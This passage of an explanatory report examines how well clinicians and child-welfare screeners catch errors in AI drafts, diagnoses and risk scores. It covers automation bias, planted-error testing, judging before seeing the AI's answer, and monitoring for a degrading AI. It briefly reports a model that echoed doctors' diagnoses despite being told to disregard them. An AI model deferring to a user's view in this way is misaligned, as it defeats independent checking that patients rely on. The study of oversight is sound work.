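A doctor can edit a draft and still miss its mistakes, so frequent editing doesn't show that the safeguard works. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues infer from their figures on uptake and editing that the drafts were safe to use, but they measured how many words the draft and the final message had in common, which doesn't show whether the doctor found the mistakes.

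Suppose a doctor's ideal reply has eleven sentences and the AI draft consists of ten of them. The draft would score about 95% on the Dartmouth measure, far above any model in the study, but it would be dangerous if the missing sentence were "take her to the emergency department now". A doctor checking the draft could rewrite all ten sentences, and look very diligent in the hospital's statistics, without adding the missing one.

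Most of the changes doctors made to AI drafts in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had little to do with errors. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from an AI draft, which they could either edit themselves or revise by giving the model instructions. When they could edit directly, they changed 34 of 144 drafts. Across both ways of editing, they made 142 changes, of which 63 deleted unnecessary detail and only 27 corrected something wrong or ambiguous. Some corrections were important, such as when a surgeon fixed a draft that assured patients no needle goes into the eye during the operation. But another surgeon left in advice to wait one week before washing one's hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", although he tells his own patients to wait two.

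Doctors also choose which drafts to use, which filters out some kinds of error better than others. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI judge to label the errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's live system. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, and the ones they discarded averaged 0.69. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts with the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Missed escalations, where the draft should have directed the patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. These differences were around one percentage point or less, which might be only one or two messages among the 132 used drafts, and the AI judge was often wrong. The evidence is therefore weak, but it fits what Biro and colleagues found.

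Newer drafts may make it harder for doctors to catch errors. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients and preferred those from two of their institution's own models to those from Epic, the medical records company. The improvement was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. If clumsy writing prompts doctors to check a draft more carefully, they will miss more of the errors made by a model whose writing improves faster than its accuracy.

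Omissions are hard for any reviewer to catch because there is nothing on the screen to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point, but it also cites a much more encouraging result, in which clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% when clinicians reviewed notes produced by speech recognition software. One likely reason is that a doctor reviewing a consultation note was usually there and remembers what the patient said. With a portal message, the doctor has to work out what is missing from what the patient happened to write.

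None of this proves that patients would be better off without the drafts. In Sharma and colleagues' study, other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced. They judged 14 of the 144 answers that doctors wrote from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of those edited directly and five of those revised by instruction. Busy doctors write very short answers and forget things, and a draft can remind them. But the study used general questions about a routine operation, and none of them was about a sick child.

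### How to measure a catch rate

In ordinary use, a hospital can count the errors its doctors correct but not the ones they miss, so it can't calculate what share they catch. The seven live studies in Hu and colleagues' review measured uptake, editing, time and opinions, but not that share.

Testers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting a known number of them in the drafts. If reviewers fix *k* of *n* planted errors, the catch rate *c* is roughly *k*/*n*. If they spoil *j* of the *m* sound drafts mixed in, the wrongful override rate *f* is roughly *j*/*m*. With these two rates and the system's own error rate, one can work out whether review reduces mistakes. The method would suit almost any system with a reviewer. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

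To run such a test routinely, a hospital would first need realistic errors. Chen and colleagues' catalogue of 59 error types, developed partly from real drafts, would be a good starting point. Clinicians would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a correction, because a doctor who adds "call us if it gets worse" to the ketoacidosis message has improved it without catching the error.

The hospital would also need a way to stop planted errors from reaching real patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing portal tools in an isolated environment, away from live records. That is safe, but doctors who log in to a test system know they are being tested. Messages from fictitious patients in their ordinary inboxes would show more accurately how often they catch errors, provided that staff have agreed to the test and the software intercepts the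 replies. The planted errors should also be rare. Biro and colleagues, whose study had errors in four of 18 drafts, suspected that doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If real errors are rarer than that, doctors may catch an even smaller share of them.

A hospital would need about 85 responses to drafts with planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around one-third to within ten percentage points, or somewhat more if the same doctors respond repeatedly. A group of 100 clinicians could supply that many in a month if each received one planted draft. One draft per person is far too few to grade any individual doctor, which might make staff more willing to take part.

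Hospitals could give the same test to software that checks drafts before doctors see them. The best version of Chen and colleagues' checker found 58% of the specific errors that a physician had identified, so it too would miss many errors.

### What patients are told

A patient who receives one of these messages may not know that AI drafted it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, so the drafts discussed in this section are exempt as long as the doctor reads them.

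Texas has required health care providers since January 2026 to tell patients when AI plays a part in their treatment, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. It is unclear whether this covers AI drafts that a doctor has edited. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to read it as a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A patient reading a doctor's edited message is arguably not doing that. Most other new state laws cover different uses of AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes rules for chatbots, psychotherapy and insurers, and laws in Louisiana and Rhode Island that require notice when AI records or documents a visit. Hospitals must therefore make much of the decision about whether to tell patients that AI drafted a reviewed message, and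 Hu and colleagues found that they still lack practical guidelines for it.

Hospitals have some reason not to tell patients that AI helped write a reply. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee read replies to hypothetical messages. They preferred the AI replies to the human ones, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. They still wanted to be told, and liked the shortest disclosure best. Outside medicine, *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites a study in which people judged their conversation partner to be less cooperative if they thought the partner was using AI-generated replies. Honesty seems worth a small drop in satisfaction, particularly when patients have said that they want to be told.

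Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a message is right. Another study in the same review found that laypeople's satisfaction with a reply did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of its information. Patients therefore rely on the doctor's name, which seems to affect their trust. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients trusted AI answers less when nobody had validated them.

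The phrase "reviewed by your doctor" can suggest more protection than the review provides. Hu and colleagues cite a simulated oncology study in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. If doctors caught a third of these, as they did with the errors planted by Biro and colleagues, review would reduce the number of dangerous drafts per 1,000 from 70 to about 47. The share of messages without such an error would rise from 93% to about 95%. These figures come from different studies and the real ones may be better, but few patients would guess that a doctor's review adds so little. A doctor's signature alone, which California allows, probably suggests even more protection because it implies that the doctor wrote the message. A post on LexBlog, a legal commentary site, raises the concern that the state's exemption could give patients a "false sense of security".

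Specific advice would help patients more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, which has its own problems, as it does in chatbots. The parent of the child with ketoacidosis might have known that she had been unusually thirsty for days, and a sentence listing the symptoms that should send her to hospital could have made up for a bad message, whoever wrote it. Not all clinicians think such sentences are worthwhile. In the Dartmouth data, they included a backup plan in only 22% of their replies, and some told the researchers that it burdens patients more than it helps them.

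## Asking doctors to judge before they see the AI's answer

The doctors who missed errors in AI-drafted messages saw each draft next to the patient's question, before they had worked out their own reply. A simple remedy would be to have doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which researchers have proposed for years as a way to counter automation bias, but the evidence that it works on doctors is limited.

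### Why judging first should help

People who see a suggested answer tend to adjust from it rather than judge from scratch, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who has just read the AI's answer of "abnormal" will listen to the patient's heart for something wrong. If she has already written down "normal", the disagreement gives her a reason to listen again. But she may also defend her own answer when the AI is right. In the review formula, judging first should raise the catch rate *c*, and it is worth doing if it doesn't raise the wrongful override rate *f* too much.

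Doctors already used checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis for similar reasons. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In others, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

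When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Forcing raised their accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people working without any AI got 49% right. Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so participants must have lost most of the gain by doing about five percentage points worse when it was right. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

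A more recent experiment gives more support to judging first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios, each with a recommendation drafted by GPT-4. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. In those scenarios, trainees who recorded their own judgement first had nearly twice the odds of reaching the right answer, and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice completely. When the advice was good, the estimated effect of judging first was slightly negative, but this could easily be due to chance.

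### Forty heart sounds

Neither of those experiments involved doctors, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. Its 48 participants are described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were resident physicians, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classed them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

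Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer. They could replay the recording and change their answers.

The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

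Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first didn't protect them. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, these figures are also the share of the AI's errors that each group caught. It also means that participants who judged first and then switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one each time.

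The experiment doesn't establish that judging first made things worse. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a rough 95% interval for the gap in the last block runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. A small benefit is still possible, but the results show no sign of the large one that the theory predicts.

The experiment has other limitations. Participants had only a recording and a line or two about the patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic would also have the patient in front of them. The AI deteriorated far faster than most real systems would. It also always deteriorated in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. Because the AI's worst answers coincided with the mismatched pictures, nobody can say how much each contributed to the result in the last block.

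### Why a recorded judgement gave way

The participants who judged first remained about as accurate at hearing heart murmurs before they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence in those first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 37.5% said it had.

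Given what they had been led to expect, deferring to the AI was quite reasonable. Imagine a doctor who is right about 80% of heart sounds on her own and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their mistakes are independent, then whenever they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{0.96\times0.20}{0.96\times0.20+0.04\times0.80}\approx 0.86$$

She should therefore usually defer to the AI, however carefully she listened. If the AI's true accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives 0.20, and she should nearly always keep to her own judgement. By recording her judgement, she can see that she and the AI disagree, but not which of these two situations she is in.

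She could in principle work it out from how often they disagree, which would be about 22% of the time with the AI at 96% and half the time with the AI at 50%. But over ten patients that means about two disagreements rather than five, and she could easily put the difference down to a run of difficult cases. A hospital that pooled thousands of judgements would spot the change quickly. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems in this broader way, since a busy doctor is badly placed to do it. Having doctors judge first could help with this monitoring even if it never improved a diagnosis, because answers they recorded after seeing the AI's would hide many of the disagreements.

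Doctors may not notice a faulty AI even when they can see what happens to their patients. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

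The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. Because they followed the label, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway, and so they missed the evidence against the label.

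### Faulty advice and better cues

Training doctors to be critical of AI is another remedy, but it doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which every doctor had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up to test whether on-screen warnings would help.

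| | Faulty advice, 2025 | Nudges, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 44, all with AI training | 72, all with AI training |
| AI they could consult | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5.1 |
| Written cases | Six | Six |
| Planted errors | In three cases, for half of the doctors | In three cases, for all of the doctors |
| Comparison group | Saw advice without planted errors | Saw the same advice without nudges |
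| Difference in diagnostic score | 14.0 points lower with faulty advice | 7.6 points higher with nudges |

In the 2025 trial, doctors who received faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. Only half of their cases contained an error, so if the errors affected only those cases, a correct first choice became about 29 percentage points less likely in them. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of the doctors consulted it. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

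The nudges showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families had rated the advice, and the light showed their average. Qazi and colleagues estimated the gain at 7.6 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This modest improvement came from telling doctors whether to trust the AI on the case in front of them, which the heart sound participants were not told. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be good at spotting planted errors. If all the models make the same natural mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will have even more reason to agree with the AI.

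Asking people to think harder may even make a useful warning less effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 members of the public planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot whose scripted replies steered them towards particular choices. People who got no help went along with 71.7% of these choices, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a warning at the right moment. Among those who also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, this doesn't prove that writing did harm, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that requiring more effort protects people better.

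The form of the AI's answer also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning in steps, which a radiologist can check against the scan. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were at greater risk of following wrong advice.

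A more radical design leaves out the AI's answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared AI recommendations with a tool that only helped people explore the evidence for a hypothesis and how uncertain it was. The 290 participants, members of the public in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without recommendations, but the amount of evidence people wanted before saying yes changed.

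To measure this, let *H* be the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The threshold for saying yes is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher value means that the person demands more evidence. One person might accept 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones, while another accepts 90% and 30%. If half of the themes are real, both are right 80% of the time, but their thresholds are 0.38 and −0.38. In a police investigation, the second person would accuse three times as many innocent people.

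Recommendations lowered participants' thresholds by between 0.19 and 0.34, from a cautious 1.16, even when people also had the tools for exploring alternatives. People given only the tools had thresholds that were not significantly different from those of people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. A lower threshold can be useful, for instance in screening for a dangerous disease, but it should be a deliberate choice. An organisation that only checks overall accuracy won't know that its reviewers' thresholds have shifted.

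### Whether human correction makes a strong AI worse

All of this assumes that a doctor's corrections are worth having. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors dispute that in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, they say, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who corrects it will probably make its results worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors get less practice.

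Their evidence for the crucial step comes largely from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. One explanation they offer is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to overrule an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Two of them have a financial stake in the answer, because Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

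The heart sound experiment offers some support. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants working with it were right only 81% of the time, so they must have overturned at least 9% of its correct answers. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, though still worse than they would have done by ignoring it. Review lowered accuracy by about nine points while the AI was working and raised it by 58 when the AI had failed completely. At those rates, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were completely broken more than about an eighth of the time. Experienced cardiologists would presumably lose less accuracy, and a missed murmur may matter more than a false alarm. Still, pooled monitoring looks like a way to catch a breakdown with less loss of accuracy.

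Language models have produced similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Doctors with the model scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%, according to the summary in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

However, the size of that penalty depends on how the doctor and the AI work together. Some of the same researchers repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they differed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that the 70 doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first, compared with 75% before any AI help. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly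 higher, so the better design brought the doctors close to the AI's score but not above it.

Judging first had no clear advantage here either, and it created a new problem: doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI then tended to agree with them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model was sometimes influenced even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answer. A safer design would withhold the doctor's judgement from the AI until the AI had produced its own.

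The main weakness in Emanuel and colleagues' argument is that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients and written cases, as they acknowledge. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to include. In a real clinic, a doctor might contribute most by noticing something that nobody typed in. AI also works without a reviewer in some real settings. Sánchez describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that met its targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist checking its readings. The trial shows that AI can work alone on a narrow task, but it didn't test whether a specialist would have improved the results.

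The American Medical Association's reply was less about accuracy. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Many patients would not, which is a legitimate reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't address the claim that the doctor's corrections would do harm.

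### What the Swedish mammography trial compared

The best evidence from real patients seems at first to favour the doctors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, an AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90% of these examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

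Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. The detection figures count a cancer as missed if it came to light between screenings:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
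| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial assigned women at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found nearly 8 per 1,000 in one and fewer than 7 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and others might never have caused harm. The number found between screenings is less open to this problem. It was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be chance. The trial shows convincingly that one radiologist with AI can usually replace two without it. The researchers didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so whether this saves lives is unknown.

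The trial also leaves the dispute with Emanuel and colleagues open, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Its results would look the same whether the AI by itself would have found 75% of cancers, meaning the radiologists raised the detection rate, or 90%, meaning they lowered it. Nobody planted errors or let the AI deteriorate, so the trial can't show how often the radiologists would catch a serious malfunction. Sánchez's review includes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

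Radiologists might still work better with AI than the heart sound participants did, because a mark on a mammogram shows them where to look and they can then judge the spot for themselves, whereas the word "abnormal" doesn't indicate any particular sound to listen for.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to the missing comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many. The radiologist may have added something, but the margins of error overlap. Even the AI-only result involved people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if the radiologists had passed it.

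The radiologists in that study read the images without seeing the AI's result, so their first judgements were independent, as cognitive forcing requires. But disagreements went to a group for discussion, which meant that no radiologist had to decide alone, with the AI's answer on the screen, whether to doubt her own judgement.

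## Risk scores that child welfare workers may overrule

Most participants in the heart sound experiment didn't notice that their AI was failing. Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also didn't notice when a fault gave them wrong risk scores, on and off, for more than two years. Yet their decisions followed the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the scores they were shown. This is some of the best evidence from real work that reviewers can stop a faulty output from taking effect, although it is weaker than it first looks.

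### From a phone call to an investigation

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener looks the family up in the county's records, which cover child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health. After the screener enters the report, the tool shows a score from 1 to 20, and the screener recommends whether to investigate. The whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes per call, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). State law requires an investigation of any alleged abuse, so screeners only have a choice about neglect and other lesser concerns.

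The score is a rank, not a probability. In the first version, one model estimated how likely a child was to be placed outside the home, and another estimated how likely somebody was to report the child again. The county divided each set of estimates into 20 equal bands, so a 20 put a child in the top 5% for predicted risk. Screeners saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report, so the average score they saw was about 13, and a family with many children was more likely to get a high score.

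If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still recommend against investigating, but a supervisor had to approve. Nobody had to approve an investigation of a low-scoring family. The rule therefore made high scores harder to overrule than low ones, which is reasonable if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit.

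### What screeners did with the wrong scores

The fault made some database queries return zero, so the model could miss parts of a family's history that the screener could still read in the records. The county later calculated the correct scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the original and recalculated scores for 11,802 reports, using decisions made up to December 2017. They left out reports that screeners had no choice about. Most errors were small, and more scores were too low than too high.

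Screeners investigated reports with the same score on the screen at different rates depending on whether that score was right, which would not have happened if they had simply followed the tool. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second.

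Screeners did much less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory and 57% of those flagged by mistake; they and their supervisors overruled the other flags. A later paper by the same researchers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports. With so few, 57% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 42% to 72%, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance. The later paper describes a "tendency toward automation bias" where the screen showed a mandatory flag, but calls this evidence inconclusive too.

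The later paper also found a more basic problem: the fault did not affect reports at random. Among reports that should have had the same score, screeners investigated those shown with too low a score more often than those shown with the correct one. If screeners had only corrected for the error, they would have investigated both groups equally often. The affected families were probably at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed, and an attentive screener might have investigated them whatever score was shown.

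The data therefore show that screeners did not follow the tool blindly, but not that they recognised its mistakes, because screeners who gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. Cheng and Chouldechova's figures suggest that screeners did give it little weight. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that an experienced screener would investigate, or about 15 percentage points across the whole scale.

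### What the model didn't know

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations for why the screeners avoided so many of the tool's errors. These explanations are based partly on conversations with county staff, and the study could not test any of them. They point out that screeners had heard the call and could open the records themselves, and that many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

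The first of these explanations fits the fault particularly well. The model had failed to read facts that were on file, so a screener who opened the file could see what the score had left out. That may also be why scores that were too high were harder to catch than scores that were too low. A screener can find worrying history that a low score missed, but to overrule a high score she has to notice that nothing in the file justifies it and then take the risk of leaving a child at home. If the county's records had been wrong, the screener would probably have made the same mistake as the model.

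Showing screeners only a score, without reasons, could have either helped or hindered them in catching the tool's errors. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen a zero next to "previous reports" for a family she knew well. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a summary might also have persuaded screeners not to open the records. The supervisor's approval is a less likely explanation for the good results, because it applied only to flagged reports, where the evidence of correction is weakest.

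Screeners can also disagree with how a model weighs the facts. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research team's account of its own study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar reasoning in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much emphasis on the past and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

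The university staff who had only a Turnitin score lacked this kind of knowledge. Permission to override is of little use without it, though having it doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a caseworker can always find some context to justify what she already thought.

### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, argued that the screeners' discretion made the system fairer. The county then told them that some of their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with the new data and got these rates of investigation:

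| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude from the difference between the second and third rows that workers reduced the tool's disparities. However, the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap barely changed compared with what happened before. The third row is also based on investigating every child the tool rated as high risk, 58% of the total, which is many more than the workers chose. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the number of investigations constant. On their figures, using the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the rest, compared with 62% and 53% when workers made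 the decisions with the tool. The workers' gap is still smaller than the tool's, but by six points instead of nearly eleven.

The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% vs 46.5%), but in the new one it was slightly less accurate (48.4% vs 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data which is better. They add that the workers weren't trying to predict the same things as the tool, so the tool's targets are a poor test of the workers' judgement.

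The county gives the tool more of the credit. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises work by Stanford University researchers, who compared October 2019 to March 2021 with the period before the tool. They estimated that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, although the county's table does not mark this as statistically significant. The table also cites a separate analysis of Allegheny data by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found a statistically significant reduction of 46%. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because the Stanford evaluation covers later years, a revised tool and part of the pandemic, and the county changed other policies over the same period.

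A smaller gap between the groups is not necessarily better. An investigation can protect a child or frighten an innocent family, and nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation.

### Kentucky's judges and workers who have only known the tool

Discretion can also undo a tool's effect. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, then gradually returned to their old habits. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020).

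The judges may have had reasons for their overrides, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial increased along with releases. But Cheng and Chouldechova cite a study by Albright in which Kentucky judges rejected the recommendation of release without money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

De-Arteaga and colleagues followed Allegheny's screeners for only 17 months after the tool was introduced, which is too short to rule out the slow drift that Stevenson saw. Later figures show no sign of such a drift. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, one extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of investigation while the fault lasted, and 1.9 points in the eleven months after its repair in February 2019. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that screeners had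 become more deferential, because a correct score should agree more often with a screener's own findings, and the county had also introduced a new version of the tool two months before the repair.

Screeners hired after 2016 may be a greater worry because they have no habits from before the tool to return to. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether such workers would catch the same errors. To find out, Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 juniors who had only worked with it. The juniors followed the score slightly more closely, with their chance of investigating rising by 1.1 percentage points per point of score, compared with 0.8 for seniors. But when an unflagged report's score was too low, juniors became 14.8 percentage points more likely to investigate and seniors 13.8, a difference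 that could easily be due to chance.

The result seems to hold for the first workers trained with the tool, but it may not hold for the next generation. The comparison of right and wrong scores ended in July 2018, when no junior worker had been in the job for two years and all of them worked alongside colleagues who had done it without the tool. Once those colleagues retire, nobody will be left to teach newcomers how to read a file without a score. An agency could guard against this by hiding the score on some calls, which would keep screeners in practice and show how their decisions without the score compare with those made with it.

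### Later evidence and a federal inquiry

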